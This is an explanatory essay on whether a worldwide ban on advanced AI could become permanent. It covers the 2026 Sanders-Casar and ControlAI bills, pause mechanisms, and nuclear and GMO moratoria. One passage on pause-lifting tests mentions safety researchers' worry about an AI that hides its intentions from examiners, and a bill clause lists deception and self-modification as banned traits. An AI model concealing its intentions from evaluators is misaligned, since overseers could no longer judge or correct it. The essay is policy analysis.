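# Permanent relinquishment of advanced AI: how likely it is and how bad it would be

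## What permanent relinquishment means

Permanent relinquishment of advanced AI means that humanity becomes able to build AI as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work but never builds it, because it has given the technology up everywhere and for good. The subject usually comes up when someone proposes halting AI development until it is safer and someone else asks whether the halt would ever end. If it might not, a government considering the halt needs to know roughly how likely that is and how bad the result would be.

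"Advanced AI" means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. It includes what many researchers call artificial general intelligence, which is on a par with capable human professionals in almost every field, and superintelligence, which far exceeds human minds. Most current bills and treaty proposals target superintelligence.

People who want to give up advanced AI mostly cite catastrophe risk, the probability that building it kills everyone or causes a comparable permanent loss. Informed people's estimates range from well under one percent to above ninety. Existential catastrophe is a broader term for human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, from any cause. People on the other side worry about stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops much beyond its present level. It isn't obvious that a world without advanced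 AI would stagnate, given how much people have achieved without it, and whether stagnation would be an existential catastrophe is a separate question.

Nearly every proposal refers to compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Regulators like it because they can count it. Ideas spread easily across borders, but training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide.

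### Four conditions

An outcome counts as permanent relinquishment only if advanced AI is feasible and its absence is deliberate, worldwide and never reversed. Each condition rules out something that people easily confuse with relinquishment.

Humanity can relinquish advanced AI only if building it is feasible. If laboratories spent the next two centuries trying to build it and never found a method that worked, the world would lack the technology, but nobody would have given it up. Feasibility is hard to establish for something nobody has built. If the world stopped work tomorrow, later generations could reasonably disagree about whether their ancestors had renounced a real technology or an impossible one. The answer depends on what people could in fact have built with the knowledge and resources within their reach, even if nobody ever finds out. The chance of permanent relinquishment therefore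 can't be higher than the chance that advanced AI is possible.

A mere slowdown does not count as relinquishment, which must be deliberate. In the mid-1970s and again around 1990, governments and companies cut spending on AI research after disappointing results, and progress slowed for years in what historians call AI winters. The funders made these cuts because they wanted better returns, not because they had decided that thinking machines should not exist, and they resumed funding when results improved.

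Relinquishment can be deliberate without a single decision by a single body. It could come from dozens of separate national laws, or from a strong enough taboo among scientists. A de facto ban, where the rules formally permit a technology but make it impractical to build, also counts as deliberate if governments can see the effect and keep the rules anyway.

National legislation can't meet the third condition by itself, because a single laboratory in one country is enough to defeat a relinquishment that everybody else observes. If Britain alone outlawed advanced AI while American and Chinese companies carried on, the technology would still arrive, and Britons would live with its consequences.

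A pause, unlike permanent relinquishment, is meant to end, either at a set date or when some condition holds. A treaty that halted development of advanced AI until researchers had learned to control it would be a pause, even if that took fifty years and many of the people who signed it did not live to see it lifted. The best-known request for a pause is a 2023 open letter, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes in a draft bill. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A conditional prohibition is similar to a pause. It is a ban that lifts only if the technology meets a stated condition, such as scientific consensus that it is safe.

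Whether a halt is a permanent relinquishment depends on how long it lasts, not on what its sponsors intend. A ban that its sponsors call permanent would not qualify if it collapsed after twelve years, but a six-month pause would if every later government chose to renew it.

### How long is "permanent"?

People use "permanent" loosely. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that a new American bill would permanently prohibit the technology, but this means only that the ban has no expiry date. Congress could still repeal it in any later year. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill, welcomed a ban as a good thing "for the foreseeable future", which does not necessarily mean forever. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*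 (2026), he allows that a temporary pause may be necessary, "maybe even one that lasts for a number of years", but objects to a permanent, unilateral ban. A ban could last much longer than "a number of years" without being permanent, and a company that replaces its best model every few months may see even a ten-year ban as permanent.

Three horizons help to keep the meanings apart: 10 years, 100 years, and 1,000 years or more.

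A ten-year ban would last longer than most of the governments that agreed to it, but most people now alive would live to see it end. Nearly everyone alive at the start of a hundred-year ban would die before it ended, so for them it would be effectively permanent. This is why the length of a delay matters so much in Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which weighs the interests of people who already exist. Of the three, only a ban of a thousand years or more comes close to the strict definition, and it is the one that matters to people chiefly concerned with the very long-term future.

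A ban is less likely to last through a longer period than a shorter one, so an argument that a worldwide ban could well hold for ten years is weak evidence that it would hold for a thousand. People also often make the opposite mistake of concluding that the risk is negligible because no ban could last a thousand years. A ban of one century would already deprive nearly everyone now living of whatever advanced AI might have done for them.

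### Where the idea comes from

The word "relinquishment" entered this debate in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy, a founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He thought a robot as intelligent as a person might be possible by about 2030. Unlike nuclear weapons, he argued, the products of these technologies could copy themselves, and small groups could build them without rare materials or large installations. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote. He wanted limits on research as well as on products, with people no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. The American decision to abandon biological weapons encouraged him, and he expected that giving up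 these technologies would require similar inspections and a code of conduct for scientists.

Joy treated relinquishment as the way to avoid a disaster. Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a catalogue of existential risks in which he listed an end to technological progress as a disaster itself. His definition of an existential risk covered extinction and any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Under the heading "crunches" he listed futures in which human life continues but never develops into something greater.

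Two entries under that heading bear on AI, and readers often confuse them. Bostrom used "technological arrest" for the case where the next stage of development proves too difficult, which is technical failure by the conditions above. The other entry is closer to relinquishment. In it, a misguided world government, or some other social order that has stopped changing, ends technological progress. Bostrom imagined a religious or ecological movement that came to dominate the world and had the means of surveillance to stay in power. Two authors had thus described the same outcome within two years, first as a remedy and then as a catastrophe, and neither gave a probability for it.

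### The proposals now on the table

For most of the following two decades, people discussed this in essays, but now legislators are discussing it too. The five most important proposals are two national bills, a public statement and two treaties. None is in force as of early December 2026.

The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House. They published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. The British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, comes from ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI. Its outline of a worldwide treaty is in the fourth row below. The public statement dates from October 2025, and the last treaty is a draft by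 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

| Proposal | What it would ban | Where | For how long | How the ban could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence; a separate pause covers the largest present-day systems | United States, with a duty to seek agreements abroad | The ban has no end date; the pause lasts until a new department has staff and rules | Repeal by Congress |
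| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | AI able to defeat the state's own security forces, and automated AI research | United Kingdom, with a duty to seek a treaty | No end date | Repeal by Parliament |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | No territory named | Until it passes two tests | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| ControlAI's treaty | Superintelligence, with limits on the steps towards it | Worldwide | No term in the outline | Agreement among the parties |
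| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Superintelligence | Worldwide | Unlimited | Agreement among the parties, which its authors hope for one day |

The American bill contains two measures that reports often blur. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on "advanced AI". Stan explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) that the bill uses "advanced AI" to mean any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, whether or not it can match people at intellectual work. GPT-4 had probably already passed that amount in 2023. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department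 to build or sell such systems.

The ban on superintelligence has no comparable provision for lifting it. Anyone who broke it could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that its sponsors liken to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and the new department would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence already built. Sanders has also described his aim as a ban on systems "that humanity cannot fully control". Read literally, that would allow a superintelligence that people could control, but the bill would ban it too, because it defines superintelligence by what a system can do.

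How much technology a country would give up under the bill depends on a few words. The sponsors' summary of 3 September covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. By Stan's account, the text introduced three weeks later covers systems that beat human performance in most domains, along with any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The earlier wording would have banned an AI that only equalled people, but the later wording might not, in which case a country could fully obey the ban and still have advanced AI.

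But Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar pointed to another clause, which bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), objects that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has the banned traits. If that is right, the bill would prohibit some existing technology as well as future systems. In Stan's milder description, self-modification is a warning sign for the department to watch for. What exactly the United States would be renouncing depends on which description is accurate.

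The worldwide part of the American bill is so far an aspiration. The bill would make it national policy to pursue international agreements, and to use tools such as export controls, to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere. In the week the sponsors unveiled it, Roll Call reported, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again.

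It is also a change from what Sanders asked for in the spring. In March he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill's title included that condition for ending the pause. The ban he proposed six months later had no condition for ending it.

ControlAI's draft bill for Britain could have a similar effect, though it defines superintelligence by the threat it poses. Under the bill, a superintelligence is a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. An AI could match people at nearly all intellectual work without meeting that definition. But the bill would also restrict earlier steps. Automated AI research, meaning AI that does much of the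 work of improving AI with little human direction, would be a crime with the same maximum penalty as building a superintelligence, life imprisonment. Materially improving an AI's ability in certain dangerous skills, such as hacking and manipulating people, would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence. A developer who avoided all of these offences might find it very hard to build advanced AI of any sort.

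The draft's prohibition has no expiry date, no review and no test that would lift it. By contrast, emergency directions, by which a minister can order a company to stop a particular activity, last at most six months before the minister must review and renew them. The government would also have to reconsider its reasoning behind the precautions for developers at least every six months. The prohibition applies only to activities in the United Kingdom, so someone who works wholly abroad commits no offence.

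The bill has poor prospects in Parliament. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it on 8 September 2026, and Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the same day that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures on national security. It is also a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

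The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, is the clearest example of a conditional prohibition. Its signers want a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a member of the House of Lords said that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed it. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, how broad it must be, or in which countries the public must agree. A petition can leave these questions open, but a law based on it would have to answer them, and a strict enough answer to any one of them could keep the ban in place for a very long time.

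*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), a *Time* essay by Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls a domestic ban a first step towards an international agreement and outlines what that agreement should contain. All parties would forgo developing, deploying and operating superintelligence. They would monitor and restrict the inputs and skills that lead to it, starting with compute, and accept verification and inspection. Other states could join later, and the parties could take measures to induce holdouts to do so. The outline does not say how long these commitments should last. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a longer plan by Miotti and several co-authors, is more specific. It begins with measures meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then builds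 an international system of oversight, and only then turns to powerful AI that stays under human control. It does not call for giving up the technology permanently.

Yudkowsky and Soares have drafted the most far-reaching proposal, a worldwide treaty of unlimited duration. They published it alongside their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title fairly summarises how likely they think catastrophe is if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. Yet they favour building superintelligence eventually, once people know how to do it without dying. This is consistent with their treaty, because "unlimited duration" is standard legal language for a treaty without an expiry date. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses the same phrase, and any party to it may leave on three months' notice. Under general treaty law, the parties can also end a treaty whenever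 they all consent. A treaty like this one would amount to permanent relinquishment only if its members refused that consent indefinitely, even after the danger that prompted it had passed.

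## How a temporary halt could become permanent

A halt can last longer than its sponsors intend. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett described three ways this could happen. A government could write an indefinite ban into law out of a general fear of AI, much as many countries have banned human cloning. It could announce a temporary pause and then keep extending it. Or it could tighten safety rules until nobody could comply in practice, creating a de facto ban. Barnett's example of such a ban is American nuclear power.

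Barnett used "indefinite" to mean restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date, and he put the chance of that at between 10% and 50%. He did not find a ban lasting centuries particularly plausible, but he thought that people living under one might come to see the absence of the technology as natural and desirable.

The two best-documented cases of a prolonged halt, Germany's nuclear moratorium and Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops, began with an end date. An end date ought to make a halt harder to prolong, because people who want it to continue need a majority to renew it. A ban with no end date continues unless people who want the technology back win a majority to repeal it.

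### Why the restart might keep slipping

Governments need some test for ending a pause, and the most natural one, proof that AI is safe, could be impossible to pass. Many safety researchers worry most about an AI that hides its intentions even from people who examine it closely, and good behaviour in tests would be little evidence against this danger. Barnett doubted that developers could meet a strict standard of proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

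A halt could also slow the research needed to end it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to go fastest just after advanced AI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. If a pause begins earlier, they never get the system they most need to study. Safety tests may also be too imprecise to settle whether a system is safe enough. In one of his models, Bostrom assumes that tests can identify a clearly terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% risk. Such tests would help someone weigh the danger of launching against the harm from waiting, but they would probably not produce the "broad scientific consensus" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

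A moratorium's supporters can reply that it need not end all at once. One supporter, commenting on Barnett's essay, expected research to continue during the halt and experts to approve particular kinds of AI for particular uses as they became confident in them. This seems more promising for specialised systems than for advanced AI, which can do nearly any intellectual work and so has no particular use that experts could approve.

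A longer pause could also make the restart more dangerous. If governments stopped only the training of large models, manufacturers would keep improving chips and researchers would keep finding more efficient algorithms. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly train systems far stronger than any the world had adapted to. Researchers call this build-up an overhang, and Barnett's figures give some idea of its size. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so at that rate it would be about 10 to 30 times lower after a ten-year pause. He also cites an estimate that in computer vision the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every nine months, which comes to a factor of about 10,000 over ten years. The estimate is very uncertain, and the factor would be much smaller if progress in algorithms depends on large training runs.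 Barnett thinks it depends mostly on small-scale work, which a pause might hardly affect.

A government that foresaw such a jump might well extend the pause, and each extension would make the eventual jump bigger. It might also lift the pause very slowly, which Barnett thinks would have much the same effect. But falling costs make a ban easier to break. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause holds until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and nobody could govern it then.

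Some people come to support a pause for reasons unrelated to safety. Barnett mentions fear of losing jobs, moral objections and simple attachment to the status quo. Evidence that AI had become safe would not change these supporters' minds. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it on technical grounds than if it follows a broad mobilisation against AI, which may stigmatise the very idea of superintelligence. But campaigners may be unable to get a pause without that mobilisation.

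Bostrom's last mechanism is procrastination. Economists usually model impatience with exponential discounting, in which a future benefit loses the same fraction of its present value for every year of delay. But people often discount hyperbolically, steeply over the near future and gently over the distant future. Bostrom's example is a person who resolves to swim but balks at entering the cold water. Exponential discounting could explain this only with a rate of about 50% a minute, which would be absurd in any other setting.

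Hyperbolic discounting could delay advanced AI forever. Suppose that launching it imposes a cost of 10 on the day itself, in danger and upheaval, and brings a benefit of 20 five years later. Suppose also that people divide the value of anything *t* years away by 1 + *t*. A launch today is then worth 20/6 − 10, or about −6.7, so they put it off. A launch in ten years' time is worth 20/16 − 10/11, or about +0.3, so they sincerely schedule one. But when the ten years are up, launching is again worth −6.7, and they reschedule. With these numbers, a launch looks worthwhile only if it is more than four years away. An exponential discounter would not keep rescheduling for this reason, because the passing of time changes the cost and the benefit by the same factor and so never alters which is larger.

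A temporary halt could become permanent even if nobody is inconsistent. A healthy 45-year-old has time to wait twenty years for safer AI. At 65 she may want it much sooner, but by then a new set of healthy 45-year-olds is making the decision, and they have time to wait too. This requires that the people with influence are never very old or very sick, which is not obvious, since the presidents of the United States, China and Russia are all over 70. On the other hand, as Bostrom notes, an old person may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild.

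### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany is Barnett's example of a pause that became entrenched. According to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, by the federal office for nuclear waste safety (BASE), a new law in April 2002 banned the construction of nuclear plants and gave the existing ones an average life of 32 years. In December 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended those lives, which would have kept the last reactor open until the mid-2030s.

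The disaster at Fukushima in Japan began on 11 March 2011. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes for three months. Deutsche Welle's *Extension on ice* (2011) described the plans as "suspended, but not stopped". On 15 March she announced that the seven oldest of the country's 17 reactors would stand idle until 15 June during a safety review. "We will know how to proceed" after that, she said, according to IndustryWeek's *Germany Shuts Down Seven Reactors Temporarily*. *Germany's reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan* (2011), from the Polish research institute OSW, dismissed the measures as mainly a publicity trick to calm people before elections.

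The seven reactors never restarted. A government-appointed ethics commission concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June, 108 days after Merkel's announcement, the lower house voted to do so by 513 to 79, with 8 abstentions. The Bundestag's roll call, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011), shows that 70 of the 79 votes against came from the Left party, which wanted a faster exit, and only seven from the governing parties. The upper house approved the law on 8 July, and it took effect in August. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, three and a half months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

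Germany's nuclear moratorium is a weaker precedent for AI than it first looks, because it returned the country to a course it had already chosen. Merkel suspended an extension of reactor lifetimes that was only three months old, and the law that followed restored the 2002 limits. Germany had also had a strong anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s. A government that paused AI would have no earlier decision of this kind to return to.

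The aftermath may be more instructive, because many of the politicians responsible now regret the exit and still cannot undo it. Ursula von der Leyen, now president of the European Commission, was one of the 513 who voted for it, and in March 2026 she called the turn away from nuclear power a strategic mistake. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed with her but called the decision "irreversible", according to Environment Africa Magazine's *Germany's phase-out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz* (2026). Part of the obstacle is that his coalition partners, the Social Democrats, oppose new nuclear plants. DW explained that he could win a vote only with the far-right Alternative for Germany, with which he refuses to work.

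The other part is physical, since all the closed reactors are at some stage of decommissioning. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that a group of former plant managers consider a restart technically feasible, but want the government to suspend the dismantling and amend the nuclear law first. They rely on a report by a consultancy and a pro-nuclear association, which estimates that up to 14 reactors could be recovered and that Germany has several more years to decide. After that, the country will have to build new plants or do without nuclear power.

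A pause on training AI models would not destroy the means of restarting in this way, since chips have many other uses and would keep getting cheaper. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to also prohibit the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI and research into better algorithms. That broader ban might destroy the means of restarting, because after a few decades few people would still know how to do the work.

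### Switzerland's five-year moratorium

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Supporters had argued that it would give scientists time to fill gaps in their knowledge, and the government soon set up a national research programme to do that. The programme could not finish before the moratorium ran out on 27 November 2010, so the government asked Parliament for three more years, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009).

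The programme reported in 2012 and found no harm to health or the environment from the plants it had studied. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway. It has now done so five times, and the purpose of the extensions has changed over time.

| Moratorium runs until | What the time was for |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Developing the science |
| 2013 | Finishing the national research programme |
| 2017 | Parliament renewed it as part of its farm policy for 2014–2017 |
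| 2021 | Writing rules to protect farms that avoid modified crops, and consumers' freedom to choose |
| 2025 | Reporting on how the two kinds of farming could coexist, and proposing rules for newer breeding methods |
| 2030 | Finishing a special law on those newer methods |

By 2016 the government had promised a legal framework if consumers became more willing to accept modified crops and farmers showed real interest in growing them, according to *Legal bases and requirements*, a chronology from the federal environment office (FOEN). The moratorium had begun as a way to find out whether the crops were safe, but it continued mainly because of what shoppers and farmers preferred, which is close to what Barnett feared.

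Large majorities in the Swiss parliament have voted to extend the GMO moratorium. In 2021 the lower house voted for the extension by 144 to 27, with 19 abstentions, according to AgroPages' *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021). In 2025 it voted 153 to 42, and the upper house followed on 5 June with no votes against. The committee behind the latest extension had wanted only two more years, but the government argued for five, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Parliament had asked for a proposal on the newer breeding methods by mid-2024. The government later promised a bill for early 2026, and according to Swissinfo the work was not far enough along to avoid a legal vacuum if the moratorium lapsed.

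So a moratorium can go on because nobody has written the rules that should replace it, and while it lasts there is little urgency to write them. The American bill has the same weakness, since Congress could prolong the pause without voting to, by leaving the new AI department short of money and staff.

Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops was originally set for five years, and by the end of 2030 it will have lasted 25. It has done the country little harm, however. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, by the federal government's biosafety committee (SECB), notes that the moratorium exempts field trials and the sale of modified crops as food or animal feed, and that Switzerland has authorised three kinds of modified maize and one of soya.

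### What ends a pause

Competition is the strongest force against a halt becoming permanent. Bostrom considers a leading AI company that pauses to take extra precautions while its rivals continue. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, and he puts current leads at a few months. States face a similar pressure. Barnett compares them to tax havens, which persist despite repeated international efforts to stop them because each one profits from undercutting the rest. He thinks the reward for breaking an agreement on AI would be far larger, since the country that did so might within a decade be richer than the rest of the world combined.

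Neither Germany nor Switzerland faced anything like this. France kept running its reactors without gaining a decisive advantage over Germany, and Swiss farmers lost little by growing non-GM maize. A country pausing AI alone would therefore probably not keep up the pause for as long as these cases suggest, at least while its rivals were still building.

Competition does much less to end a worldwide halt. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless procrastination as long as there are several independent actors. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. If such a body enforced its ban tightly, development could not continue anywhere, and no country could learn from another's experience, as the Swiss can with crops that other countries grow.

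One commenter on Barnett's essay argued that people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause rather than accept the totalitarian control that Barnett thinks a very long one would need. Bostrom also sees room for narrower agreements. The United States and China might suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres stood idle. Such an agreement would be harder to prolong than the Swiss moratorium, since two rival governments would have to agree to each extension.

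## Technologies the world has held back for decades

Germany and Switzerland gave up technologies that their neighbours kept using. Permanent relinquishment would require every country to hold back, so technologies that the whole world has done without for a long time should provide better evidence.

An unbuilt technology is evidence of this sort only if it was feasible, somebody had a strong incentive to build it, and they were stopped by concern about harm to others rather than by cost, indifference or a quarrel between ministries. If a company drops a product that loses money, that gives little reason to think it would drop a profitable one to protect strangers.

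AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, uses much the same definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of downsides that would not directly affect them. These downsides can be ethical objections, dangers to people with no recourse, or risks that the decision-maker does not believe in. The last kind is relevant to AI because some of the people building it think the danger is small.

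### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, never built or abandoned. He rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case carried over to advanced AI. He called the strength ratings subjective and warned that many cases needed much more investigation.

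*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) discusses about twenty technologies that were delayed or abandoned, for varied reasons. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of this simple improvement. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust, and the physicist Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, was never built. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and have given up most of them.

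Maas concludes that technologies are sometimes stopped for reasons other than doubt that they will work. In a few cases, governments seem to have held back because of the risks, their treaty commitments, their international standing or public pressure. He finds the record of restraint imperfect, but better than one would expect if everyone followed their interests, and often better than people at the time expected. Restraint by a single country was easier when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the project, or when the public disliked the idea. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all.

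AI Impacts has looked at fewer cases more closely. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that Jeffrey Heninger researched for the group (nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials) and eleven plausible ones that the group has not investigated, including CFCs and airships.

In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which is quicker than waiting for them to catch the disease. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, such trials might have brought covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Yet nobody ran a challenge trial of a covid vaccine until several vaccines had been approved after ordinary trials. AI Impacts attributes much of this to the ethics boards that approve medical research. People blame a board when a trial it allowed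 goes wrong, but rarely for the deaths that a trial it forbade would have prevented.

The group's main lesson from the three cases is that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Scientists have the most influence while a technology is young, because politicians and the public look to them to judge what is acceptable. A country that stops deploying a technology also stops learning how to make it cheaper and safer, so the technology continues to seem not worth the money or the risk.

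AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear who could have captured the value, which is the weakest point in its evidence. Earlier vaccines would have been worth a great deal to the world, but they might have earned Pfizer very little extra, because people would still have wanted the vaccine a month or two later. The incentive in these cases might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and companies and governments pass up the smaller sum more readily.

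### Disagreement over what the lists show

Maas thinks any such list is bound to be too short, because people remember the weapons that states built and the arms treaties that failed, while proposals that nobody pursued get a footnote at most. He also thinks that when a state passes up a powerful weapon because of its risks or on moral grounds, later observers tend to assume that the weapon was never workable, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been.

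Critics answer that many entries on Maas's list were unworkable, or at least not good enough. Their main example is the early electric car, which in the 1900s had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars. Maas attributes its decline to culture, saying that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. The critics blame its battery. The energy that a battery of a given size could hold rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, so the batteries of 1910 must have been very poor by modern standards.

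Maas's defenders reply that these things should not be separated, because if buyers had cared more about exhaust fumes, carmakers might have invested more in batteries, and batteries might have improved sooner. That may be true, but nobody in 1910 could have bought the improved battery. If a technology might have become good after decades of extra investment, that doesn't mean anyone was tempted by it and turned it down.

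Both complaints seem partly right, and they don't cancel out. Maas is probably right that many cases are missing, but several of the ones he has fail the tests above. The weavers didn't know what they were missing, and the sawmill investors feared the law, not the harm. Neither side makes much of another problem, which is that Maas and AI Impacts both went looking for restraint. AI Impacts describes its search method as brainstorming, asking around and reading. Neither collection includes technologies that frightened people but were built anyway, so the lists can't be used to calculate the probability that the world will hold back, though they do supply cases to examine one at a time.

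### American nuclear power

In 1973 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. This was already lower than its earlier projection, according to Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, and the share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. The gap in generating capacity is larger still. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, written by Gielecki and Hewlett for the Energy Information Administration in 1994, cites a 1972 forecast of 825 to 1,500 gigawatts by 2000. The country had 99 gigawatts in 1994. Between 1978 and 2013 no American utility began building a reactor that it later finished.

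Nuclear power was clearly feasible, since France gets about 70% of its electricity from it. To estimate the value forgone, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) supposes that nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, at a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour. This would save $16 billion and prevent roughly 20,000 premature deaths from air pollution each year. Replacing natural gas instead would save little money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, so the larger estimate assumes that reactors would replace all the remaining coal power.

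The $20 saving depends on a guess about what reactors would cost under different rules. The investment bank Lazard put the cost of electricity from new American reactors at $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour. AI Impacts lowers this to $60 by assuming South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of American costs. One critic of nuclear regulation thinks $30 to $40 is possible.

It is harder to tell whether concern about harm to others stopped the utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975, kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Environmental litigation also mattered. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, the Calvert Cliffs court case considerably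 delayed every plant then under construction or on order.

But safety rules alone don't explain the timing of nuclear power's decline in the United States. Gielecki and Hewlett report that utilities never finished a reactor ordered after 1973, which was two years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission existed and six years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Growth in electricity demand fell from 7.3% a year in the 1960s to 4.6% in the 1970s and 2.8% in the 1980s, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). Utilities needed fewer new power stations, so they cancelled the most expensive ones. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear plant cancellations*, a federal review of cancellations up to 1982, attributes them to problems of demand, finance or regulation.

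The 55.8% forecast is also a poor measure of what the country gave up. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* compares several models from the early 1970s and finds that all of them drastically overestimated how much energy Americans would use in 2000. Overestimating energy use also inflates a forecast of nuclear power's share, because utilities can change the mix quickly only when they are building many new plants. Restraint, slow growth and bad forecasting each explain part of the gap between 55.8% and 20%, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

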